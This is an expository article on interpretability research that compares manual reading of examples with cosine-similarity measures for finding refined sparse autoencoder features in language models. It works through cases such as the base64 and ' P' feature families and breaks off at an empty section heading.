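# Manual inspection versus cosine similarity for finding refined sparse autoencoder features

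## What refined features are and how the first ones were found

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the inner activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at each layer, as a long vector of numbers. The individual entries of this vector, called neurons, are poor units for interpretation because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues suspect that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons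 by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own mixture of neurons. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

The units a sparse autoencoder learns are called features, and the full set of them is its dictionary. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size before training. In a larger dictionary, several narrower features, called refined features, often replace a broad one. Researchers look for them mainly by reading the text on which features fire or by computing how similar the features are to one another.

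### What an SAE computes

An SAE works in two steps. Given a vector $x$ from the model, the encoder first assigns every feature $i$ a number:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i\cdot(x-b)+c_i\big)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature either stays silent or fires with some positive strength. That strength is the feature's activation on the token. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

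$$x\approx\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset and $d_i$ is a vector of length one, the decoder direction of feature $i$. When the feature fires, it adds $d_i$ to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises activation, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher sets, which pushes nearly all features to zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

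Each feature has two directions. The encoder direction $e_i$ determines when the feature fires, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what it adds to the reconstruction. The two can differ a lot. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the 2023 work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between each feature's encoder and decoder directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues also noticed that when features have similar decoder directions, their encoder directions are further apart, which helps keep one feature from firing on another's tokens. So two features can add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction and still fire on different text.

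A feature also affects what the model predicts next. In a one-layer model, these effects are easy to approximate by multiplying the feature's decoder direction through the remaining weights. This gives one logit weight for each possible next token, which measures how much the feature raises or lowers that token's score. The SAE isn't trained on these effects, so they are an independent check on an interpretation of the feature.

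In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call the unit an SAE learns a "latent", because recovery is supposed to establish whether that unit matches a feature of the model. The caution is reasonable, since an SAE will return a dictionary even if nothing in the model corresponds to its entries. "Feature" is still the common word for the learned unit, and that is what it means here.

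### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) with a single layer and 512 neurons. They kept the sparsity penalty fixed and varied the dictionary size. Most of their examples come from three dictionaries, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features. Concepts that had one feature in the smallest dictionary had several in the larger ones. For example, base64, a way of writing data as text, had one feature, then three, then many more as the dictionary grew. One even larger dictionary has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of context.

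They named this feature splitting and conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar ones. On this view, a dictionary with too few entries to represent each feature separately covers a cluster with one broad feature, the parent, which matches each of them only roughly. A larger dictionary has room to split the parent into more specific features, its children.

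The definitions of a child feature in use are not equivalent. Templeton and colleagues describe split features as "geometrically close and semantically related" to the original but more specific. Their example is a San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary that becomes two features at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) instead defines splitting by coverage, meaning that the broad unit is approximately the union of the narrow ones, which hardly overlap. A feature that fires only where the parent fires but has a very different decoder direction is a child by coverage but not by closeness. Coverage is the better definition for comparing the two methods, because defining children by closeness assumes that cosine similarity will find every refined feature.

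### Mathematics, physics and the letter P

The 2023 paper contains two families of refined features that its authors traced in different ways.

The first example is a group of three features in the 512-feature dictionary that represent tokens in technical settings. Bricken and colleagues compared features across dictionaries using a masked cosine, which measures how similar two features' activations are on the tokens where one of them fires. They linked two features when this value exceeded about 0.4. The three broad features were linked to finer ones for particular subjects, and also to separate features for "the" and "a", which precede slightly different sets of noun phrases.

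Features at one autoencoder size could split at the next, but they could also merge, so the links between sizes did not form a tree. This makes it harder to say which features refine a given one, because a refined feature may be linked to several broader features and cover only part of each.

The logit weights support the links. The broad feature for "the" in mathematical prose raises the logits of generic continuations such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". A refined version for machine learning raises those of "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology raises those of "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory raises those of "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". These are sensible refinements, and cosine similarity found them without using the logit weights. The cut-off of 0.4 deserves less confidence, because Bricken and colleagues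 chose it to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing some of the richness of the splitting. They did not calibrate it against known parents and children, so a missing line is weak evidence that two features are unrelated.

The second family came from what looked like a fault in small dictionaries, which contained many features that fire strongly on one token, apparently on every instance of it. One fired on " P", a P with a space before it, which appears when the model splits " Pattern" into " P" and "attern". Such a feature is odd because the model could get the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which, without using neurons. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the model has many " P" features, which fire in different contexts and have different effects on the neurons and predictions, and that the small dictionary had lumped them together. In larger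 dictionaries, the one feature split into a "zoo" of narrower ones.

According to a footnote to this passage, the authors found these refined features "by manual inspection rather than by cosine similarity". They give no reason for the difference in the paper. Perhaps they tried the masked cosine and it linked too few of the " P" features, whose cosines may have been low. Or perhaps somebody browsing the larger dictionaries noticed the features and saw no need to compute anything. The authors also don't specify which cosine they meant, although the masked one is the natural guess, since they had just used it for the mathematics and physics features. The footnote shows that, in at least one case, people who had a similarity measure available relied on reading instead, but it does not report that cosine similarity failed.

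Cunningham and colleagues (2023) independently found a similar family around the same time by inspecting text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, they checked which tokens activate a feature that fires almost entirely on apostrophes and saw that it does not fire on some of them. Two other features fire on apostrophes in different contexts, such as those in "we'll" and "don't".

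All of this work is three years old, and the method has changed since. Penalizing total activation is now one design among several. The survey by Shi and colleagues covers SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, SAEs that learn a separate firing threshold for each feature, and SAEs whose dictionaries nest inside one another so that the broad features must reconstruct the input well without the narrow ones. Language models now write many of the feature descriptions that people used to write. Newer evidence also challenges the conjecture behind splitting. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of many sizes on two text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches at every larger size up to 131,072, which suggests that many features never split.

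### Finding, deciding and naming

"Finding" a refined feature can mean picking it out of the dictionary, establishing its relation to the parent, or working out what it responds to. Manual inspection and cosine similarity are not equally suited to these tasks, and what counts as an error differs from task to task.

Finding refined features means narrowing a whole dictionary to a shortlist. Comparing all 512 features of the smallest dictionary with all 16,384 of the largest of the three takes about 8.4 million cosines, which a computer can calculate quickly. A person can't compare that many pairs by hand and has to narrow the search another way, such as by looking only at features that fire on a particular token. If a feature is missed at this stage, later steps can't recover it, because they only judge and describe features on the list. Strictly speaking, features can't be mislabelled yet.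 The equivalent error is a false candidate, an unrelated feature on the list, which wastes only a little time if the next step catches it. The search should therefore err on the side of including too much.

It is hard to decide whether a candidate refines the parent. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, point out that comparing features by their decoder directions, activations, effects on the output or written explanations can give conflicting answers. They prove that two features can have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation cosine of 0, or the reverse, even when both SAEs reconstruct the model's vectors perfectly. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains that decoder cosine measures whether two features write in similar directions, but not whether they are active on the same tokens.

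Suvorikova and colleagues also work out an idealised split that shows how much the choice of measure matters. The children divide the parent's tokens among themselves with no overlap, each child fires exactly as strongly as the parent on its own share, and all of them have the parent's decoder direction. Every decoder cosine between parent and child is then 1, while the activation cosine is the square root of the child's share of the parent's total squared activation. With ten equal children, the activation cosine is about 0.32, so each of ten perfect refinements would fail a plain activation cut-off of 0.4. Masking, which counts only the tokens on which the child fires, raises the activation cosine to 1.

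At this stage, a miss is a true child that the researcher rejects, for example because its score falls just under the cut-off or its examples look unrelated to the parent's. Mislabelling is the opposite error: treating a related feature as a child. This is easy to do with cosine similarity. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further out. All of these are related to the bridge, but none is a narrower kind of reference to it.

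In principle, naming comes last, but in practice people often name a feature first and use the name to judge which feature it refines. A name has to distinguish a refined feature from its siblings. "Fires on the token P" is true of every feature in the " P" family, so it doesn't identify the refinement. A name can also be wrong. The feature for "the" in mathematical prose fires most strongly on "the", but it also fires on words such as "special" and "this", which also precede noun phrases. A name that mentioned only "the" would omit the feature's role in predicting the noun phrase.

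Researchers can keep the three jobs apart. *ESSI* (2026), discussing SAEs for image models, distinguishes the first from the last, saying that labelling features after training is more straightforward than starting from a concept and locating the features that match it. Templeton and colleagues separated all three when they checked whether their dictionaries covered particular concepts. For each concept, they ran a short prompt that mentioned it and took the five features that fired most strongly on the prompt's last token. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human rater judged whether the explanation specifically picked out the concept. Even in the 34-million-feature dictionary, they could find features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model they were studying can list all of them. They took this as a sign that the dictionary was incomplete,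 which is probably right for the most part. But a borough feature that ranked sixth on the prompt, or one with a vague machine-written explanation, would also have counted as absent.

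## The case for reading examples by hand

Researchers who read features by hand argue that a refined feature is of little use until somebody knows what separates it from its siblings, and that the difference is often something nobody would have thought to measure. Their best example is a family of three features for base64 text, which Bricken and colleagues told apart by reading examples. These researchers don't usually claim that the method is quick or complete.

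### How a manual search works

A manual search usually starts with a token or a context, such as a passage of Arabic. The researcher runs it through the model and lists the features that fire on each token. Bricken and colleagues published two browsing tools for this. One shows every feature active on a given passage. The other has a page for each feature, with examples of the text it fires on, the next tokens it makes more or less likely, and how the model's predictions change when its contribution is removed (ablation).

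The researcher then reads a feature's examples at several activation strengths. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and each feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, because a unit that responds to several unrelated things can seem to respond to only one if the researcher reads only its strongest examples. For example, about 98% of the tokens are Arabic when their main feature for Arabic script fires strongly (above 5), but only 25% are when it barely fires.

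Logit weights are a second source of evidence. The Arabic feature raises the scores of Arabic characters and of the fragments that the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) breaks them into. The researcher uses the examples and the logit weights to write a rule for when the feature fires, then looks for exceptions to it.

Places where a feature unexpectedly fails to fire often lead to related features. The main Arabic feature did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer splits a character in two, the main feature fires only on the second piece and a third feature fires on the first. By checking which features fire in these gaps, a reader can find many of the related features without computing any similarities, and also learn which tokens each one fires on.

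Finally, the researcher tests the rule on text not used to form it. A program can do this for Arabic because the script has its own range of character codes. Bricken and colleagues scored 40 million tokens for how likely they were to be Arabic, and the scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the feature's activation. They also found that ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and that holding features like this one at a high value made the model generate text that fitted the interpretation.

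For most features nobody can write such a program. Bricken and colleagues give text about fantasy games as an example of a context that is hard to define. The researcher then has to write the criteria by hand. *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting*, a small independent study, did this for a feature that fires on hyphens. It required a successful split to yield a feature that fires most strongly on the hyphen in "I'm a multi-millionaire", barely fires on those in "long-standing" and "3-point landing", and promotes words that make sense after "multi-". Checks like these take little effort, and they were enough to sort 12 training runs into successes and failures. But they only recognise a split that the researcher already has in mind, in this case one seen earlier in another dictionary.

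### The three base64 features

The single base64 feature in the 512-feature dictionary seems to fire on every token of base64 text. The three that replace it in the 4,096-feature dictionary jointly cover the same tokens. Bricken and colleagues first present one of these simply as the base64 feature, mentioning that two others are active in the same contexts, and test it with a score for each string $s$:

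$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{base64})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the string if each character is drawn at random from the 64 permitted characters, each with probability 1/64. The denominator is the product of the frequencies of the string's tokens in the training data. A high score means the string is much more likely as base64 than as ordinary text.

The feature's correlation with this score was only 0.38, about half the figure for Arabic. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to the score. Hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, also score high because their characters are all legal in base64 and such strings are rare in ordinary text, but the model has a separate feature for them. This explanation is reasonable but probably incomplete. The name "base64" was too broad for this member of the family, which also doesn't fire on single digits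 inside base64 strings, and that must lower the correlation too.

Bricken and colleagues then asked why the feature did not fire on all base64. Reading the examples suggested that it fires mostly on letters and that another base64 feature fires mostly on digits. This distinction seems odd, because digits and letters in a random string are equally uninformative about what follows. They found an explanation in the logit weights, which show that the two features promote largely the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives much lower weights to digits. One of the paper's authors, posting as thebasepoint (2023), counted ten exceptions to an otherwise high correlation between the two sets of weights.

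The cause is the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits. It would never split a string into "Bq", "8", "9" and "mp", because it would make "89" a single token. The token after a single digit therefore can't start with another digit. So even in perfectly random base64, a single-digit token helps predict the next token, and the digit feature uses this.

The third feature was harder to interpret because it fired on some base64 strings and not others, with no obvious rule. According to thebasepoint, a colleague named Brian Chen noticed that it fired strongly on "ICAg", which is base64 for three spaces. Bricken and colleagues mention "ICAgICAg", or six spaces, as their first clue. Runs of spaces are common in computer code and very unlikely in an image or an encrypted file, so the feature might be firing on base64 that encodes readable text.

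Chen ran the feature's examples through a base64 decoder, and thebasepoint reports that every one came out as plain text, usually snippets of code. Bricken and colleagues compared all three features in the same way. The top examples for the third contained stretches that decode to ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation, while none of the top examples for the letter and digit features did.

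This check could somewhat overstate the result. An excerpt may begin partway through a group of four characters, so Bricken and colleagues had to choose where to start decoding, and they chose the stretch that gave the most printable characters. Chance is still a poor explanation. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable ASCII, so a random group of four base64 characters decodes to three printable ones about 5% of the time, and four such groups in a row do so about seven times in a million. The contrast with the other two features is also strong evidence. A greater weakness is that the check covers only the strongest examples. A more demanding test of the rule would be to encode some new prose and some random bytes and see whether only the prose makes the feature fire.

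### What a similarity score could have shown

Cosine similarity could have found this family. Bricken and colleagues note that the three features have similar decoder directions, and base64 features form a visible cluster in their two-dimensional map of all the decoder directions. A researcher who listed the nearest neighbours of any one of the three would probably have found the others.

The scores would not have shown what each feature is for. The letter and digit features predict nearly the same tokens, so their decoder directions are similar, and the cosine between them doesn't identify the ten tokens on which they differ. The two features rarely fire on the same token, so their activation cosine is presumably near zero, as it would be for two unrelated features. Masking would correctly link both to the broad base64 feature but would not distinguish one from the other.

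Somebody could subtract one set of logit weights from the other, and the largest differences would be for ten digits. That is a good way to find the distinction, but it is already a form of manual inspection, since a person has to notice that the tokens are digits and work out why digits matter. Even this might fail for the third feature, because its strings are distinguished by the data they encode, and someone had to think of decoding them.

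Olah and Jermyn make this argument more generally in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They say a single number works well for deciding between a few known hypotheses, but researchers in a young field don't yet know which hypotheses to consider, and a number rarely leads them to a new one. In the base64 case, a program could have checked Chen's idea of encoded text with a standard decoder, but until Chen had that idea there was nothing to compute. Thebasepoint goes further and calls this capacity for surprise the true test of a new technique. Thebasepoint also reports that nearly all of the many features that looked like bugs turned out, on careful inspection, to reflect subtle properties of the model.

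Olah and Jermyn trust a qualitative observation when it has so much structure that neither noise nor the measuring instrument could have produced it, as with the first drawings of cells seen through a microscope. A set of strings that all decode into code snippets comes close to that standard. Most refined features are not that striking. Someone who reads twenty passages containing "the" and decides that they are all about machine learning could much more easily be seeing what they hope to see, and Olah and Jermyn concede that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative work.

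### How far to trust a human reader

Bricken and colleagues tried to guard against this with a blinded rating. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored features and individual neurons without knowing which were which. For each one he formed an interpretation from its examples and logit weights, then gave points on a fixed scale:

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
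| Fit between the interpretation and the tokens on which the unit fires | 0–5 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the tokens the unit promotes | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The highest possible total is 14, because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens has no misfits to separate. Jermyn scored the 11 activation intervals separately, so a feature could do well on its strong examples and badly on its weak ones. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons in total. The median for features was 12, well above the 8 that the team subjectively regarded as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it.

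The gap is too large to attribute to the rater's mood. But the study had only one rater, an author of the paper who had helped write the scale. It also measured whether features make sense to a person, not whether a person can tell which features refine a given parent or find all of them. For example, a feature could score 12 even if its name also fits its siblings.

Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement of interpretability. They had looked for one, but a measure of the total information in the SAE and its data, for example, did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. Olah and Jermyn describe a later case at Anthropic in which a change to SAE training looked promising based on summary statistics, until the team inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

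Another experiment in the 2023 paper shows one source of the human advantage. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their model's weights, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. An automated score, which measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from a written explanation, gave these meaningless features a higher median than the real ones. Many of them fire on a single token, so they are trivial to explain. The human ratings favoured the real features, in part because the scale gives points for sensible logit weights and the shuffled model has none. Manual inspection succeeded here, but in large part because the scale made the rater look at outputs. When the language model judged the tokens each feature promotes instead, the shuffled features scored no better than chance.

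Newer studies still check automatic methods against human judgment. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on a training method meant to reduce feature splitting, three annotators worked through 30 features to test whether a language model could replace them. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two blinded researchers independently rated whether a system's interpretations of 40 features were plausible, and they agreed on 37, well above what chance would give. However, judging an existing interpretation is easier than writing one from raw examples, and a plausible interpretation may still be too broad.

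People also catch mistakes in the metrics. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) introduces a score for how reliably a feature fires on newly generated text that ought to activate it. Its appendix shows eight randomly chosen features that do well on this score but badly on automated interpretability. Most of them look interpretable to a person reading their examples. The appendix also shows eight features that are easy to explain but never fire on the new text. For three of these, the examples suggest that the generated passages may be at fault, because they open with the words meant to activate the feature.

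### Reading in dictionaries of millions

The rating study covered 162 units, including the neurons, which would be only 4% of a 4,096-feature dictionary even if all of them were features. Jermyn scored an average of fewer than three of the 11 intervals for each unit. Bricken and colleagues call the work labour intensive. At five minutes per feature, which seems optimistic for anything subtle, reading the 4,096-feature dictionary would take about 340 hours, and reading the 34-million-feature dictionary that Anthropic trained the following year would take around 1,400 working years.

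The largest recent effort at hand annotation falls far short of this. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues annotated about 6,600 SAE features from three image models, 200 for each layer. They worked by hand because the automated alternatives for images mostly match features against a fixed list of concepts, which may not include subtle features. One feature they found resembles the digit feature for base64. It detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the grid of square patches into which the model divides an image. An automatic label of "corner" would have missed this condition.

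Kim and colleagues also found that features in the middle layers often stand for abstract things, such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point, and take much more thought to interpret than features at other depths. Researchers may also disagree about what a feature shows, so the team wrote definitions for its categories and repeatedly cross-checked one another's labels, which added to the work.

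A person looking for the refinements of one feature doesn't need to read a whole dictionary, though. Ranking the features first is one way to reduce the reading. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces SAEfarer, a tool that lists features in a table with figures such as how often each one fires and how often the classifier makes mistakes when it does. The user picks the promising features and interprets them by reading their examples on a separate page. So far only five doctoral students have tried the tool, in a pilot, and it helps with refined features only if the ranking happens to bring them up.

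Starting from a prompt saves more work. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers trace the steps a model takes to reach a particular answer. They use a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the outputs of some of the model's layers from earlier activity. Their largest dictionary has 30 million features, but on average only 235 are active on a token. They then discard the features that have little influence on the answer. For one prompt about an acronym, the default settings leave a graph of 55 nodes, which a person can read in an afternoon.

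Ameisen and colleagues label these features by hand. They sometimes start from an automatic label, but they generally found human labels more reliable. They give no figures for this, so the claim rests on the team's experience of reading a great many features. They also group related features by hand. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of a name containing "Digital", three features respond to that word in different cases and contexts, and the team treats them as one because only the word's first letter matters for an acronym. They tried clustering features by decoder direction and by their connections to other features, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on decoder cosine alone, since the team had good reason to want an automatic method to work. But their groups depend on the prompt, and the same three features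 would have to stay separate for a question about capital letters.

Reading only the features that fire on a prompt takes less work, but it can't guarantee finding all the refinements of " P". Someone looking for them all would have to try many words and contexts, and the next one might still turn up another.

Manual inspection usually covers only a sample of a feature's behaviour, but it can cover all of it in a small enough domain. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model adds two numbers below 100, which allows only 10,000 possible pairs, and plotted each feature's activation on every pair. Some features were very narrow. One fires when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

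They then tested these interpretations on 36 + 59. When they reversed the sign of the features that respond to a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. When they did the same for the final 9, the corresponding prediction was 92, from adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91.

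## The case for similarity measures

Reading features prompt by prompt finds only the refinements that those prompts activate. A similarity measure scores every pair of features, so a search can cover a whole dictionary, including features that nobody thought to look for. Comparing Anthropic's 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet with the 34-million-feature one would take about 34 trillion cosines, which one modern graphics processor could probably compute within a few hours as a single large matrix multiplication.

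Scores are also repeatable. Researchers who apply the same formula to the same SAEs and text get the same number, even though they may disagree about what the same twenty examples have in common when they read them.

Similarity scores also don't depend on what a researcher expects a feature to mean. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts, where a single vector represents each abstract. They trained separate SAEs on astronomy and computer science abstracts, then looked for similar features across the two fields. Ten pairs of features had decoder cosines above 0.95, and their activation similarity averaged 0.91, although their labels had little to do with each other. In one pair, the labels were "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". A researcher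 going by the labels would have had little reason to compare these features. Perhaps both features in that pair respond to small structures inside larger ones, and the machine-written labels describe only the field that supplied the examples.

### What each measure compares

The cheapest measures need only the SAE's weights. Decoder cosine compares what two features, $j$ and $k$, add to the reconstruction. Decoder directions have length one, so it is just their dot product:

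$$d_j\cdot d_k$$

Encoder cosine compares the weights that determine when the features fire:

$$\frac{e_j\cdot e_k}{\|e_j\|\,\|e_k\|}$$

Encoder cosine similarity leaves out the offset $c$, which sets how well the input must match the encoder direction before the feature fires. Two features with the same encoder direction and different offsets have an encoder cosine of 1, but one fires on only some of the tokens that activate the other.

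Other measures need a sample of text. Activation cosine treats each feature as a list of its activations on the same tokens $t$:

$$\frac{\sum_t f_j(t)\,f_k(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t f_j(t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t f_k(t)^2}}$$

It is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if their activations are always in the same proportion. The Pearson correlation first subtracts each feature's average activation, $\bar f$:

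$$\frac{\sum_t (f_j(t)-\bar f_j)(f_k(t)-\bar f_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_j(t)-\bar f_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (f_k(t)-\bar f_k)^2}}$$

Activation cosine and Pearson correlation nearly agree for features that fire rarely, because the average activations are close to zero. They differ for features that fire often. If two features each fire at strength 1 on a random half of all tokens, their activation cosine is about 0.5 by chance, while their Pearson correlation is about 0. Bricken and colleagues used the correlation to match features between two separately trained language models. Decoder cosine would have been meaningless there, because a neuron in one model has no particular relation to the neuron in the same position in the other.

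Logit-weight similarity compares how features affect the model's predictions. It uses the same correlation, but replaces each feature's activations with its logit weights and $t$ with the possible next tokens. In practice it is noisy. The matching Arabic features in the two models had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. Both features raised the scores of Arabic tokens, but most tokens aren't Arabic, and the small weights on those tokens looked almost random.

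In the most extreme case, two features had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative logit-weight correlation. Both fire mostly on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predict the full stop that follows, which was the only token with a high weight in both models. A low logit-weight similarity is therefore weak evidence that two features do different things. The pair stood out because its two scores disagreed, which counts against Olah and Jermyn's view that numbers rarely lead researchers to new hypotheses. Bricken and colleagues learned from it that at least one token in 10,000 of their training data is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal in a citation.

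The most direct way to compare effects is to remove each feature and see what changes. If $F$ computes the model's logits from the vector $x$, the effect of ablating feature $j$ is

$$\Delta_j(x)=F\big(x-f_j(x)\,d_j\big)-F(x)$$

and the similarity of two features' ablation effects is

$$\frac{\sum_t \Delta_j(x_t)\cdot\Delta_k(x_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\|\Delta_j(x_t)\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t\|\Delta_k(x_t)\|^2}}$$

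This comes closest to measuring whether two features do the same job in the model, but it requires a separate calculation for every feature on every token. Bricken and colleagues judged that to be too much computation even in a one-layer model. They instead multiplied each activation by the feature's logit weight for the token that actually came next. Correlations between these products closely tracked the activation correlations, so they considered activation correlation a good proxy for both kinds of similarity. They limited this conclusion to their one-layer models, and it may not carry over to deeper ones, where many later layers process what a feature adds.

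### Why rare children need masking

Suppose a parent fires at strength 1 on 1,000 tokens, and a child fires at strength 1 on 10 of those tokens and nowhere else. By the coverage definition, the child is a perfect refinement. Its activation cosine with the parent is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{1000}\,\sqrt{10}}=0.1$$

In a sample of a million tokens, the Pearson correlation is also about 0.1. The similarity of ablation effects can be just as low. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the rest of the model is linear, this similarity equals the activation cosine multiplied by the cosine between the features' effects on the output. The similarity is therefore still 0.1 even if parent and child have the same decoder direction.

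The score is low because the parent is active on 990 tokens where the child is inactive, which also makes the parent the broader feature. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 would not solve the problem, because a feature that fires on 1,000 tokens and shares only 100 of them with the parent also has an activation cosine of 0.1 but is not a refinement.

The masked cosine separates these two cases. If $T_j$ is the set of tokens on which feature $j$ fires, and $\cos_T$ is the activation cosine computed only on the tokens in $T$, the masked cosine is

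$$\max\big(\cos_{T_j}(f_j,f_k),\;\cos_{T_k}(f_j,f_k)\big)$$

On the child's 10 tokens, both features always have an activation of 1, so the cosine is 1. On the parent's 1,000 tokens, it is still 0.1. The masked cosine is the larger of the two values, 1, so it identifies the perfect child. For the feature that shares 100 of its 1,000 tokens, the masked cosine is about 0.32, below the cut-off of 0.4 that Bricken and colleagues used.

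That cut-off is still lenient. When all activations have the same strength, the masked cosine is the square root of the share of the rarer feature's tokens on which the other feature also fires, so a cut-off of 0.4 admits any pair with more than 16% overlap on those tokens. Very rare features are a particular problem, because a feature that fires only once in the sample has a masked cosine of 1 with every feature active on that token. Bricken and colleagues left the rarest features out of the comparison. The masked cosine is better suited to shortlisting candidates than to deciding which of them are children.

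Taking the larger of the two values also hides which feature is broader. When the features come from different dictionaries, the dictionaries' sizes usually make this clear, but a single dictionary can contain both a parent and its children. To find such families, O'Neill and colleagues counted the documents on which two features fire together and divided by the number on which one of them fires. In the example with 1,000 tokens, dividing by the child's count gives 1, while dividing by the parent's gives 0.01. They linked pairs of features whose value exceeded 0.1 and treated the more frequent feature in each pair as the parent.

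In the smallest astronomy dictionary, child features fired with their parent feature about 11 times as often as with one another, as expected for narrow topics under a broad one. In the largest computer science dictionary, the ratio was only 1.2. The method builds families from the strongest co-occurrences, so it should favour a high ratio even if the families aren't very meaningful. A ratio of 1.2 is therefore weak evidence of a hierarchy.

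### Encoder or decoder directions

Most researchers who compare weights use the decoder. Bussmann and Leask do so in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), following a suggestion by Neel Nanda. An encoder direction has to detect its own feature while avoiding interference from others, so it partly reflects which other features are in the dictionary. The decoder direction determines what the feature does once it fires.

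O'Neill and colleagues give the same reason, with some evidence. In their largest computer science SAE, the cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions averaged 0.57 and tended to be slightly lower for features with close neighbours.

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that training prevents encoder directions from reliably lining up with the concepts their features represent. A language model's activation vectors cluster around an average direction, and a feature whose encoder direction was close to that average would fire on nearly every token. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so training pushes encoder directions to be almost perpendicular to the average.

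They also argue that training already removes features with duplicate encoders. Two features that always fire together at the same strength could merge into one whose decoder direction is the sum of theirs, which would give the same reconstruction with fewer active features. The usual training objective doesn't directly penalise two features that have similar decoder directions but fire at different times, so these duplicates can survive.

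Zhang and Wang's example comes from a dictionary of about 65,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. One feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their encoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.21, and their decoder vectors 0.74. On a sample of text, the features fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations in prompts where neither feature was active. Both additions raised the score of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their overall effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

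These features very likely serve the same function in different contexts. Encoder cosine similarity would probably not have revealed the relationship. This is only one pair, but Zhang and Wang made a broader check by comparing decoder cosines with the similarity of the features' written explanations. They found a rank correlation of 0.42, so features with similar decoder directions tend to have similar descriptions, but there are many exceptions.

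The argument for preferring decoder cosine to encoder cosine is convincing, but activation measures test directly whether a child fires on the parent's tokens, which neither cosine does.

When two features are nearly the same, it often makes little difference whether they are compared by encoder or decoder direction. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares a public SAE with one trained on text from a single domain. Most features with a close match by decoder direction also had one by encoder direction, but a smaller group had different partners depending on the direction used. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts features as shared only if both cosine similarities exceed a cut-off. This sensibly guards against false matches, but it is too strict for finding families of refined features because it would reject pairs like "the" and "whose".

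### Nearest neighbours and cut-offs

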